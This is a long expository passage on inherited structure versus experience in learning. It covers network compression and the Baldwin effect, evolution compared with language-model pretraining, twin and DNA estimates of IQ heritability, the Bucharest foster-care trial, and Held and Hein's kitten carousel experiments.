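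But a network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than a network with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Shuvaev and colleagues suspect that digits are too simple a task to require general visual features. Transferring only the last two layers of the photograph network to house numbers also slowed learning. Compression can preserve the large network's general knowledge, but it doesn't reliably make specific knowledge general.

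Results were more encouraging in simulated running. Without compression, a simulated cheetah often learned to move forward by tumbling or sliding on its back. With a modest 4.9-fold compression, it learned only normal gaits, and it adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

Unlike a genome, the small network learns directly from the large network's trained weights. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their method biologically unrealistic and Lamarckian, meaning that acquired traits are inherited. They expect ordinary evolution to have a similar net effect. For that to happen, learning must influence genes without being written into them.

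### How learning can guide evolution

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed such a way in 1896, and Hinton and Nowlan simulated it in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each simulated organism has 20 connections that can be on or off, and only one of the $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible settings is useful. An organism with 19 connections right is no better off than one with none, so natural selection cannot favor organisms that are close to the useful setting.

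Each connection has a gene, which can be 1 (fixed at the right setting), 0 (fixed at the wrong one) or ? (left to learning). During its life an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its ? connections and stops if it finds the right one. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) gives the cost of this search. An organism that succeeds on guess number $g$ has a fitness of

$$F = 20 - \frac{19\,g}{1000}$$

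and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. A single 0 makes success impossible, because learning can't change a fixed connection. For organisms without any 0s, these rules give the following averages:

| Connections left to learning | Chance that one guess succeeds | Chance of success within 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 3% | 1.3 |
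| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | Nearly 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | No guess needed | 100% | 20 |

Learning lets fitness rise gradually as an organism gets more of the correct genes, instead of jumping only when it has them all. An organism with ten correct genes and ten left to learning has a good chance of finding the answer, so it tends to have more offspring than one with only five correct genes. It passes on its ? genes, the ones left to learning, without the settings it discovered. But its correct genes spread, and later organisms have less to learn. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

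In the original run, 1,000 organisms evolved for 50 generations. *How to Shift Bias* reports that their average fitness reached about 11.6, compared with an expected value of about 1 without learning. Evolution may never fix every connection genetically. According to the table, fixing the last five raises average fitness only from 19.4 to 20, so there is little selection pressure to replace learning that is already quick and reliable.

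The size of the benefit depends on the problem Hinton and Nowlan chose. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) disputes the general claim that learning makes evolution faster, and points out that no efficient method can find a lone spike in a fitness landscape unless something smooths the area around it. If 19 correct connections were worth more than 18, selection could approach the answer without learning. Learning might then slow evolution down, since organisms with worse genes could make up the difference during their lives. The right setting also stays the same for all 50 generations. If it kept changing, a fixed gene would soon be a handicap. The simulation therefore proves that learning can guide evolution, but not that it usually does.

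In the simulation, which genes survive depends partly on what organisms do, including their own trial and error. This complicates the idea that organisms receive their genes passively. But a descendant that inherits 20 correct genes did none of that searching, and its ability comes from its ancestors much as a program's abilities come from its programmers.

### The case for comparing evolution to pretraining

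Developers train language models on trillions of words, while people learn language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million, according to Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. People often defend the models by saying that evolution is to a person what pretraining is to a network. If that is right, comparing word counts leaves out most of what went into the child. Zador similarly suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name as "supervised learning" for the way engineers train networks on labelled examples. He describes two nested loops, in which evolution adjusts genes over generations and learning adjusts connections within a lifetime. When an artificial network starts from random weights, its training has to do the work of both.

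In *Model Connectomes*, Kotar and Tuckute (2025) tested whether inheriting wiring from an earlier model helps a language model. They trained a network with 124 million weights on 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They then removed the fifth of its weights closest to zero and reset the rest to a fixed size, keeping only their signs. After six rounds of training and pruning, a quarter of the connections remained. A new model started with this wiring and trained on 100 million other tokens, roughly the amount of language a child encounters by age ten.

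The model with inherited wiring predicted text better than a standard model with all its connections, trained on the same small dataset, and did better on two tests of everyday reasoning and knowledge. A third model, with equally sparse but random wiring, did worst at predicting text, so the benefit came from which connections were kept, not from having fewer. In a larger version, a model pruned from 417 million weights to 109 million learned about as well from the small dataset as the standard model did from the full 4 billion tokens.

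Useful knowledge can therefore survive as a pattern of connections, even after the exact weights are gone. But Kotar and Tuckute, who don't claim to imitate real evolution, took the pattern from text much like the text the new model then learned from. Human genes have had no comparable chance to adapt to English, which is far too young. The pattern is also too detailed for a genome. Specifying it takes about one bit per possible connection, and even one bit for each of the $10^{14}$ actual connections in a human brain would fill more than 16,000 human genomes.

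Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, came closer to Darwinian evolution because their networks never inherited learned weights. In each generation, 100 networks trained on a small task, such as learning that a canary can fly and sing. The researchers scored the networks after training, but bred the next generation from the best networks' starting weights, plus random noise. After 4,000 generations, the networks were no better at the task before training than unevolved ones, but they learned it in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

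Shuvaev and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with photographs. Their generated networks started well but then improved at the same rate as networks with random weights. Knowledge and the ability to learn quickly are therefore separate, and a learner can inherit either without the other. The evolved networks saved about 1,450 passes of training, but only after some 40 million passes in earlier generations. Midler and Pan Vazquez also measured the speed-up on the same task that had guided the evolution, so it isn't evidence that the networks would learn other tasks faster.

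### Where the comparison breaks down

Genes do not store an organism's experiences. Pretraining adjusts a network's weights after every batch of text, so the network can store particular facts, such as the capital of France. But no child is born knowing that fact, however often her ancestors heard it. Natural selection responds only to how many offspring an organism has, regardless of what it saw or learned. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, note that a whole life therefore counts as a single data point for evolution. Zador adds that engineers who reuse a trained network usually copy all or much of its wiring, while animals inherit only what fits in the genome.

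Evolution also shapes more than a starting state. In the scheme that Dupoux and colleagues propose, genes determine three things:

- the architecture of the brain;
- the initial strengths of its connections;
- a controller that decides how experience changes them, what to pay attention to and when to switch between watching and acting.

Dupoux and colleagues also describe an inherited curriculum, in which infants begin with blurred vision and limited control of their limbs, keeping early learning simple. In AI, human researchers do most of this by choosing the architecture, data and training procedure. If evolution has a counterpart in AI, it is therefore pretraining together with the research behind it. Dupoux and colleagues propose a blueprint and have not built a system that follows it, but their division of labour describes current practice well.

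Evolution supplies drives, among other things. Selection favours animals that reproduce, but animals mostly pursue more immediate goals, such as exploring and playing. A toddler doesn't choose to be curious, but her inherited curiosity leads her to reach for a new toy unprompted, and what she does with it affects what she learns next. Pretraining on a fixed body of text doesn't require a network to initiate anything, because the network predicts text its developers have selected, and its predictions don't affect which text it is trained on next.

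Another possible objection is that evolution shapes wiring while pretraining shapes weights. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, provide a way to judge how much this matters. They trained 430 models built on four common architectures. For each one they used meta-learning, which tunes a network's starting weights on many small tasks so that it can pick up a new one quickly. One test was to tell apart 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters after seeing five examples of each, where guessing scores 5%:

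| Architecture | Random starting weights, 200 training steps | Tuned starting weights, one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, designed for images | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| Transformer, the type behind most language models | 11.9% | 89.6% |
| Multilayer perceptron, with few built-in assumptions | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| LSTM, an older design for sequences | 8.3% | 26.0% |

With random weights, the convolutional network beat the transformer by more than 60 percentage points. Tuning the weights cut the lead to about five points, though the LSTM still did poorly. On the simpler task of learning rules such as "red and striped" from examples, tuning made all four architectures about equally good. The same inductive bias can often be built into either the wiring or the weights, so it is a weak objection to the comparison that evolution works on wiring rules. Griffiths and colleagues likewise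 stress that a pretrained network can have quite different inductive biases from an untrained one. It is therefore wrong to treat a language model that is about to learn a new task as a blank slate.

The tuned weights failed badly on unfamiliar problems. In one test, networks had to work out a remainder function, such as what is left after dividing by 7, from noisy examples. Bencomo and colleagues tuned the weights on divisors up to 20 and then tested them on divisors from 21 to 40. The average squared error rose from below 0.3 to above 50 for every architecture. With 100 examples and numbers written in binary, the LSTM's error after one training step was 112.8 from tuned weights and 37.6 from random ones. Its curves still resembled those of the divisors it already knew, even though the examples clearly fit a different one.

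A genome may offer some protection against this kind of mistake. Zador argues that rules short enough to pass through the bottleneck must be fairly generic, which makes them more likely to work in new situations. As evidence, he cites the similar wiring of the brain areas for vision and hearing. Bencomo and colleagues found a partial parallel in the convolutional network, whose built-in assumption about images made it the least sensitive to a change of alphabets between tuning and testing. But Shuvaev's digit network, whose initial weights had passed through a bottleneck, still learned to recognize clothing more slowly than a network that started from random weights. A small genome alone is therefore not enough, and the variety of problems that shaped the inheritance also matters.

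## Twins, adoptees and children raised in institutions

A human genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, but differences between genomes still affect how well people solve problems. Researchers compare relatives to estimate how large this effect is. They usually report heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within one population that is associated with genetic differences. They usually measure intelligence by IQ, a test score scaled so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

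### The twin method

Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Both kinds of twins normally grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in IQ, genes are the obvious explanation. Haworth, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *The heritability of general cognitive ability increases linearly*, describe the standard calculation, which divides the differences between people into three shares:

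- $A$ is the genetic share, or heritability.
- $C$ is the shared environment, meaning whatever else makes children in one family alike.
- $E$ is everything that makes even identical twins differ, such as illnesses, friends and errors in the test.

Identical twins have all of $A$ and $C$ in common, while fraternal twins have half of $A$ and all of $C$. Their correlations (0 for no similarity, 1 for a perfect match) should therefore be:

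$$r_{\text{identical}} = A + C \qquad\qquad r_{\text{fraternal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}A + C$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.80 for identical twins and 0.50 for fraternal twins. The difference, 0.30, is half of $A$, so $A$ is 0.60. The shared environment accounts for the rest of the identical twins' similarity, $0.80 - 0.60 = 0.20$. The remaining share, $E$, is $1 - 0.80 = 0.20$.

The calculation assumes that families and schools treat fraternal twins as similarly as they treat identical twins, in every way that affects IQ. If sharing more friends and classes adds 0.05 to identical twins' correlation, the true heritability in the example is 0.50. The method also assumes that parents pair up at random, but people tend to choose partners of similar intelligence, so fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. If they share 60%, the same two correlations imply a heritability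 of 0.75. Haworth and colleagues couldn't measure this effect in their data, but they doubted that it would change the trend with age.

The formulas treat genetic effects as additive, meaning that each gene contributes the same amount regardless of the others. But some genes may matter only in combination. If so, the formulas overestimate heritability, because identical twins share every combination and fraternal twins share few.

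The assumption that genes and environments act separately is the hardest to defend. If a gene helps only children who have books at home, its effect depends on both the gene and the books. But identical twins in one home share both, so the method counts the whole effect as genetic. Sauce and Matzel (2018), in *The Paradox of Intelligence*, argue that intelligence involves much of this interplay and that standard estimates hide it. The method also can't separate a direct effect of genes on the brain from an effect that runs through behaviour. If identical twins love puzzles because of their genes and get better at reasoning by doing them, the benefit of the practice counts as genetic.

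### Why heritability rises with age

Experiences accumulate over a lifetime, so one might expect genes to matter less and less. Haworth and colleagues found the opposite when they combined six twin studies from the United States, Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, with about 11,000 pairs in all:

| Average age (range) | Twin pairs | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Heritability | Shared environment | Everything else |
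|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (4–10) | 2,680 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| 12 (11–13) | 4,934 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 17 (14–34) | 3,075 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The three age groups contain different twins, who took different tests in different countries, so something other than age could explain part of the rise. *Genetics and intelligence differences* reports this criticism but adds that studies following the same twins or adoptees over time also find an increase. The rise is clearest for general ability, the common factor behind scores on different tests. For narrower abilities such as memory and processing speed, *The genetics of specific cognitive abilities* gives an average heritability of 37% before age 7, 60% from 7 to 11, and 46% in adulthood.

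Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013), in *Explaining the Increasing Heritability of Cognitive Ability Across Development*, distinguish two possible causes of the increase. In "innovation", new genetic influences appear as a child grows, perhaps because some genes start to affect the brain only at puberty. In "amplification", the same genetic influences have growing effects. Haworth and colleagues favour amplification, because studies that follow children over time find that genes contribute mainly to the stability of IQ and not to changes in it. They suggest that children increasingly "select, modify and even create their own experiences", partly because of their genes. A girl who finds reading slightly easier than her brother may read more, and the gap between them may have grown by the time they are 17. But twin correlations alone can't confirm this explanation, since they would be the same if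 the amplification happened entirely inside the brain.

### Estimates from DNA

Geneticists can also look for the genetic differences directly. In a genome-wide association study, they test variants (places where people's DNA differs) one at a time, checking whether people with one version score higher than people with another. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect. The largest genome-wide association study of intelligence included 269,867 people, and common variants accounted for 19% of the differences in their intelligence. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias*, a 2026 paper, contrasts that figure with estimates of 60% to 80% from studies of twins and siblings.

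Most of these studies look only at common variants, but *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 unrelated volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more DNA than others, and heritability can be estimated from how much more similar those pairs' test scores are. The estimate for fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) was 0.33. The same team compared 171,446 pairs of relatives in the UK Biobank and got 0.41, a difference that could be due to chance.

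| Method | Heritability of intelligence |
|---|---|
| Twins and siblings | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank | 0.41 |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | 0.33 |
| Common variants only | 0.19 |

Several things contribute to the gap between the top and bottom of this table. Methods that use only common variants miss the rare ones, and even Wainschtein and colleagues left out variants carried by fewer than about 1 in 5,000 people. Missing variants can't explain why relatives in the UK Biobank gave a lower figure than twins, though, because relatives share rare variants too. Some of that difference probably comes from the test, which gave UK Biobank volunteers only two minutes for reasoning questions. Errors in a short test lower the heritability estimate. Some of the rest may arise because the twin method's assumptions fail, for example if identical twins are treated more alike than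 fraternal twins.

DNA-based estimates can also be too high. People whose ancestors lived in the same part of Britain tend to share both DNA and schools, and Wainschtein and colleagues found that their estimate for fluid intelligence was inflated until they corrected for place of birth. Parents also shape the child's upbringing as well as passing on genetic variants. If variants associated with high scores lead parents to read aloud more, the child's DNA will predict her score partly because of what her parents did. Geneticists call this genetic nurture.

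Comparing siblings largely removes these problems. Brothers and sisters have the same parents, and chance determines which half of each parent's DNA a child receives. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to have the higher IQ, the parents' income or education can't be the reason. *Life without sex*, a genetic study of people who have never had sex, explains that scores for traits linked to social status predict differences between siblings less well than differences between families. But *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores* describes a recent study within families which suggested that common variants still contribute substantially to differences in intelligence with the parents' influence removed. How much of the association is direct is still debated, according to *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development*, another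 2026 paper.

Commentators disagree about what the new figures mean. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* notes that three DNA-based methods, in different populations, all give an average heritability of about 30% across many traits, and argues that estimates from comparing relatives include an unknown amount of environmental influence. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* observes that both camps consider the debate over but disagree about who won. For intelligence, a heritability of 0.33 from a two-minute test is probably too low for general ability, and 0.8 is probably too high. If a child's genes incline her to choose certain activities, even a perfect comparison of siblings would count any benefit she gets from them as genetic.

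### A randomised trial in Bucharest

Twin studies mostly include ordinary homes. Early in this century, tens of thousands of Romanian children lived in institutions where each adult looked after many children, so infants had food and shelter but little conversation or affection. In 2001 American researchers and Romanian colleagues began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which remains the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project* (2023) describes its design:

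1. The researchers screened 187 children in six institutions and excluded 51 with serious medical conditions. The remaining 136 were between about 5 and 32 months old.
2. They wrote the children's identification numbers on slips of paper and drew them from a hat. Half the children went to the foster care group and half to "care as usual".
3. Bucharest had hardly any foster care, so the researchers recruited, trained and paid 56 foster families. The children joined them at ages from 7 to 33 months, on average at just under 23 months.
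4. The researchers tested the children at 30, 42 and 54 months, and again at about 8, 12 and 18 years.

The draw made the two groups alike at the start, apart from chance. Earlier studies lacked this safeguard, and adoptive parents may have picked the healthier or livelier children. Humphreys, King and colleagues, in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, report the results at age 18:

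| Group | People tested | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to foster care | 49 | 73.5 |
| Assigned to care as usual | 46 | 64.7 |
| Never lived in an institution | 40 | 94.8 |

After allowing for people whose abilities were too low for the test to measure, Humphreys and colleagues estimated the benefit of foster care at 9 points. Because the study included so few people, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. Earlier rounds of testing, including the one reported in *IQ at age 12 following a history of institutional care* (Almas, Degnan and colleagues, 2016), had found differences between 5.3 and 8.6 points, so the gain did not fade as gains from early education programmes often do. A draw from a hat decided who went into foster care, so these people had no more control over this lasting influence on their ability to solve problems than over their genes.

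The 9 points probably understate the harm of staying in an institution. The researchers did not keep anyone there for the study, and as Romania reformed its child care, all but 13 of the care-as-usual group moved into families by age 18. Humphreys and colleagues still counted every child in their originally assigned group, because regrouping children by where they ended up would have undone the randomisation. The gap of about 26 points between people who had lived in an institution and those who never had is weaker evidence, because those groups were not randomly assigned and may also have differed in prenatal care and early nutrition.

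Children placed earlier tended to have higher IQs, but the evidence on timing is less clear. Among the foster children, IQ at 18 was about 0.8 points lower for each month of delay, a result on the edge of statistical significance. When the 2023 analysis combined IQ with physical growth and brain activity, the advantage of earlier placement shrank with age and was no longer detectable at 16. The researchers didn't randomise when a child moved. All the foster children moved before the age of three, so the trial can't show how well a child would recover after moving at six or ten. Staying with the same foster family mattered more in adolescence, although difficult behaviour or a low IQ may have caused some placements to break down.

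Humphreys and colleagues found that the quality of care they saw on video at 30 and 42 months accounted statistically for about half of the gain. Better food, schools or neighbourhoods may also have helped. Foster parents talked to the children and comforted them, and they also responded to what the children did. The trial changed both at once, so it can't separate the effect of what the children received from the effect of what they learned by acting on people who responded.

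Later reports from the trial cover other outcomes. PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* describes better everyday functioning at 18 in the foster care group. *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, published in 2026, followed participants to an average age of 22.6. Those assigned to foster care had a higher body mass index and larger waists than those assigned to remain in institutions, so foster care did not improve every outcome.

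### Adoption and schooling

Adoption separates the parents who supply a child's genes from those who supply the home. If adoptees resemble their birth parents in IQ, genes or life in the womb must be responsible, and if they resemble their adoptive parents, the home is probably responsible. However, agencies screen adoptive families, so few adoptees grow up in very bad homes, and the comparison can miss the effects of such homes.

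Adoption from institutions covers a wider range of conditions. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children who spent 1 to 43 months in severe deprivation in Romania before British families adopted them, along with 52 children adopted within Britain. *Is there evidence of a causal link between childhood maltreatment* calls it a natural experiment because it compares children who by circumstance endured different amounts of deprivation. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* reports that the Romanian adoptees had lower IQs as adults, and that unusual brain structure partly explained this. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports the same general pattern across many older studies, in which children adopted later tended to have lower IQs. The Bucharest draw makes it much harder to attribute that pattern to families choosing the most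 promising children first.

School affects IQ too, and over a much more ordinary range of experience. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, with over 600,000 people in total. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* gives their results for three kinds of study:

| What researchers compared | Gain for one year of education |
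|---|---|
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |
| People who did and didn't get an extra year of basic schooling | 2.1 points |
| People with similar earlier IQs who went on to more or less education | 1.2 points |

The cut-off comparison is convincing because two children born days apart can differ by a whole year of schooling. Norway provided another good test when it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, at different times in different areas. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each added year raised men's IQ at 19 by about 3.7 points.

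The 1.2-point figure for higher education is less secure. IQ tests measure ability imperfectly, so two people with the same earlier score may differ in ability, and the abler one is more likely to continue studying. That person could then score higher on a later test even if university added nothing. Schooling may also raise scores by improving vocabulary or arithmetic rather than general reasoning.

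### How heritability can be high when environments matter

Schools and foster homes can have large effects even when heritability is 0.66. Heritability is the share of the differences in a population that is due to genetic differences, and an environment can have a large effect while creating few differences. If every child gets an extra year of school and gains 3 points, the average rises by 3 and twin correlations stay the same.

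A harmful environment can also be too rare to add much to the variation in IQ. Suppose 1 child in 1,000 grows up in conditions that lower IQ by 25 points. The variance of IQ, a measure of how much scores differ, is $15^2 = 225$. The deprivation adds about $0.001 \times 25^2$, or 0.6, which is less than 0.3% of the total. Researchers studying ordinary twins could estimate the heritability of IQ at 0.66 without detecting the effect of that deprivation.

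Heritability changes when the population changes. If a country gave all its children equally good homes and schools, environmental differences would shrink and heritability would rise, although the genes would be the same. In *How heritability misleads about race*, the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of earrings. When only women wore earrings, wearing them was highly heritable because it correlated with a difference in chromosomes, but women wore them because of fashion. He also points out that genes give people five fingers on each hand, but the number of fingers has a low heritability because most differences come from accidents.

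For the same reason, a heritability of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 of a woman's 100 IQ points came from her genes and 40 from her upbringing. She needed genes to grow a brain and other people to learn a language. Both contributed to everything she can do, so her score can't be divided into a genetic part and an environmental part.

### Small advantages that grow

Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Genes can't have changed that fast, so the environment must have had a large effect. Yet twin studies suggested that environmental differences mattered little among adults. In *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, Dickens and Flynn (2001) proposed that ability and environment reinforce each other.

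They use basketball as an illustration. A boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game, so he plays more. He improves, joins the school team and gets a coach, who helps him improve further. His identical twin, raised elsewhere, probably goes through the same process. A twin study will then count the training as a genetic effect, because the twins' shared genes led them both to train.

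A simplified version of the model shows how this can produce a high heritability:

$$M_t = g + k\,M_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $M_t$ is how far a person's ability is above or below average in year $t$, $g$ is the constant yearly effect of her genes, and $u_t$ is that year's luck, such as an inspiring teacher. The feedback $k$ is how much each point of last year's ability adds to this year's by bringing her better surroundings.

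Let $k$ be 0.75. A genetic push of 1 point adds 1 point in the first year, another 0.75 in the second, 0.56 in the third, and so on towards a total of $1/(1-0.75) = 4$ points. The effect of a single year's luck fades from 1 point to 0.75 to 0.56. Suppose genes and yearly luck vary equally between people. In the long run, the variance due to genes is $1/(1-k)^2 = 16$, while the variance due to luck is $1/(1-k^2)$, about 2.3. Heritability is therefore $16/18.3$, or 0.875, even though genes and luck were equally strong at the start.

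A lasting change in the environment is amplified fourfold, just as a genetic advantage is. In this example, if everyone's surroundings improved permanently by one standard deviation of yearly luck, average IQ would rise by about 14 points. Dickens and Flynn add a "social multiplier", through which people who become more able also improve the surroundings of everyone they deal with. Dickens told Scientific American that heritability is therefore not very useful for judging the direct impact of genes on IQ.

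In the model, a child's genes may affect her ability at 17 partly through what she does, including which books she opens and which friends she seeks out. On this account, agency helps to build intelligence, and the genetic share in a twin study includes agency's contribution but does not measure it separately. Dickens and Flynn also concluded that early education programmes would have more lasting effects if they taught children to look for demanding activities after the programme ends. The Bucharest results fit this idea fairly well. The 2023 analysis suggests that early foster care may have led to good experiences later, and that these helped to preserve the gain.

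John Loehlin argued that IQ is more stable from year to year than Dickens and Flynn's model allows, and that adding this stability makes the model produce implausible results. David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers argued that if people had become better matched to their environments over time, differences in IQ should have grown. Dickens and Flynn replied that IQ is not stable enough to cause the problem Loehlin described, and that the match between IQ and environment has not increased much.

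Brookings' *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn* (2016) answers the later objection that Dickens and Flynn gave no evidence that the match between genes and environments is large or grows with age. It cites the rise of heritability with age, but this is weak evidence, because the model is supposed to explain that rise and innovation could explain it too. Michael Mingroni also objected to calling an influence environmental when people's genes lead them to it. The paper replies that the same feedback also magnifies influences unrelated to genes, which it must do to explain the Flynn effect.

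The model also doesn't require the child to do the choosing. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, whom the Brookings reply quotes, described a shift with age from "predominantly passive, to reactive to active" links between genes and environments. In a passive link, parents who pass on genes for verbal ability also fill the house with books. In a reactive link, a teacher notices a quick pupil and gives her harder work. Only an active link depends on the child's own choices, and how much of the amplification comes from those choices can't be determined from twin correlations or DNA. To measure that, a researcher would have to give two learners the same experiences and let only one of them control those experiences. Nobody could do this to children for long, but psychologists have tried it with animals.

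## Kittens that walked and kittens that were carried

Richard Held and Alan Hein showed pairs of kittens almost the same scenes but let only one kitten in each pair control its own movement. Their paper, *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), describes ten pairs. The two kittens were at opposite ends of a bar that turned on a central post, inside a drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness. The other sat in a small hanging box, which gears and chains moved to match the walker's movements, so both kittens passed the same stripes. The carried kitten could move its head and legs, but its leg movements didn't change where it went.

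The kittens spent three hours a day in the apparatus and the rest of the time in the dark. Eight pairs had never seen light before, and the other two had seen it only while a holder kept them from walking. When a walking kitten first began to stretch out its paws towards a surface, after about 30 hours on average, Held and Hein compared the pair on three tests:

1. Paw placement. The experimenter holds the kitten and lowers it towards the edge of a table. A normal kitten stretches out its front paws before it touches the table.
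2. Blinking. An object approaches the kitten's face, and a normal kitten blinks.
3. The visual cliff. The kitten stands on a board across a sheet of glass. On one side a patterned surface lies just under the glass, and on the other it lies far below. A kitten that sees the difference steps down on the shallow side.

The walking kittens passed all three tests, choosing the shallow side of the cliff in 120 of 120 descents. The carried kittens did not place their paws or blink, and they chose the shallow side in 64 of 120 descents, close to the roughly 60 expected from guessing. Their pupils still reacted to light and their eyes followed moving objects, so they were not blind.

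Two of the carried kittens stayed on the same daily routine for a total of 126 hours, about four times as long as a typical walking kitten had needed to pass, and still failed. The other eight performed normally after spending 48 hours in a lit room where they could walk freely.

Held and Hein concluded that self-produced movement, together with the changes in view it causes, is necessary for developing visually guided behaviour, which would make it an enabling factor. The carried kittens' quick recovery partly supports this, because it shows that they had working eyes and lacked only some kind of experience. But it also limits the conclusion, because the missing experience did not have to come at a particular age and two days of it were enough. The lit room gave the kittens both new things to look at and the freedom to walk, so the recovery alone can't show which they needed.

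It is also unclear what the carried kittens failed to learn. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, report the objection that both kittens in a pair may have had exactly the same visual experiences. The carried one may only have failed to learn how to connect what it saw with commands to its legs. If so, the experiment tested whether the kittens could use vision to guide movement, not whether they could see depth.

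### One kitten, two kinds of experience

To check whether being carried had made the kittens generally timid or inactive, Held, Hein and their colleagues gave one kitten both kinds of experience, according to Bermejo and colleagues. The kitten sometimes walked with only one eye uncovered and at other times was carried with only the other eye uncovered. When it later used the eye that had been open during walking, it stretched out its paws and avoided the deep side of the cliff. With the other eye, it failed both tests.

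A timid or sluggish kitten would have failed with either eye. The ability was also narrow, in that the kitten seems to have learned a link between one eye's view and its own movements. It could have used a general understanding that drops are dangerous whichever eye was open. Similarly, in a further experiment on reaching, kittens could guide a paw accurately only with an eye that had previously seen their paws.

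Another follow-up raised a problem with the original comparison. Kittens that first rode as passengers and then took the walking role needed more hours to learn to stretch out their paws than kittens that had walked from the start, so being carried seems to have done some harm of its own. A carried kitten could push with its legs, but the stripes moved at times and speeds unrelated to the pushing. It may have learned that its movements didn't affect what it saw, and then had to unlearn this. By removing the kitten's control, Held and Hein had also disrupted the relation between its movements and its view.

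A modern version of the carousel has the same problem. Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe an experiment in which pairs of mice stood on large trackballs in front of screens. When one mouse walked, its screen changed to match, and the other mouse's ball and screen moved in the same way. Recordings from the brain's main visual area showed that this area needed movement and view to be coupled in order to develop normally. But the second mouse could still try to move differently from its ball, so, like the carried kitten, it experienced an irregular relation between effort and result. The experiment therefore can't show whether the second mouse's visual area was affected by the lack of control or by the lack of regularity.

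### Prisms and wheelchairs

Held had already studied the question in human adults wearing prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Someone who reaches for a cup while wearing them misses it at first. With practice the error shrinks, and when the prisms come off, the person misses in the opposite direction for a while. This aftereffect shows that the person has adapted and is not just aiming to one side on purpose.

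In one experiment described by Bermejo and colleagues, participants marked where they saw the corners of a square, before and after watching their own hand through a prism that shifted their view. Some moved the hand themselves, some had an experimenter move it, and some kept it still. Only those who moved it themselves corrected for the shift. Similarly, Held found that participants who walked around wearing prisms adapted, while those pushed in a wheelchair did not.

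He explained this by the regular relation between movement and vision. Normally, turning the head to the right shifts the view to the left by a matching amount. Prisms change this relation, and the wearer has to learn the new one by moving and seeing how the view changes. When another person moves the wearer's body, she sends no commands to her own muscles, so she has nothing to compare the changing view with.

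A third study, in which participants drove the wheelchair themselves, complicates any explanation based on agency alone. They decided when to start, where to go and when to stop, yet they adapted only when they walked. Held and his colleague concluded that the feedback must come from the particular behaviour that is adapting. Bermejo and colleagues expect that drivers would adapt given more time, and that experienced wheelchair users would do so sooner, because steering a wheelchair is a skill with its own relation between effort and result.

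Other laboratories had trouble repeating Held's result. Several found that people adapted equally well whether they moved themselves or somebody else moved them, and a few reported adaptation without any movement. Even in Held's own studies, some passive participants adapted partly or fully. Critics suggested that people watching their hand through a prism can notice that they see it in one place and feel it in another, and that this conflict is the same whoever moves the hand. The psychologist Irvin Rock concluded that self-generated movement matters only because it "allows for certain kinds of information to be registered". By the time Held left the subject in the 1970s, most researchers thought that self-generated movement helped people adapt but was not essential.

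### Toy cars and a cart that kittens could drive

Walk, Shepherd and Miller (1988) challenged the carousel experiment most directly, in *Attention and the Depth Perception of Kittens*. They suspected that the carried kittens had been bored, because they circled past the same stripes for hours and had little reason to look at them, whereas a walking kitten has to watch where it is going.

They therefore gave kittens that couldn't walk something to pay attention to. Some sat in a stationary cart and watched toy cars race around a track. Others rode in a cart that they could start by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side of the visual cliff from the shallow side, but kittens with similar exposure to light and nothing to hold their attention could not.

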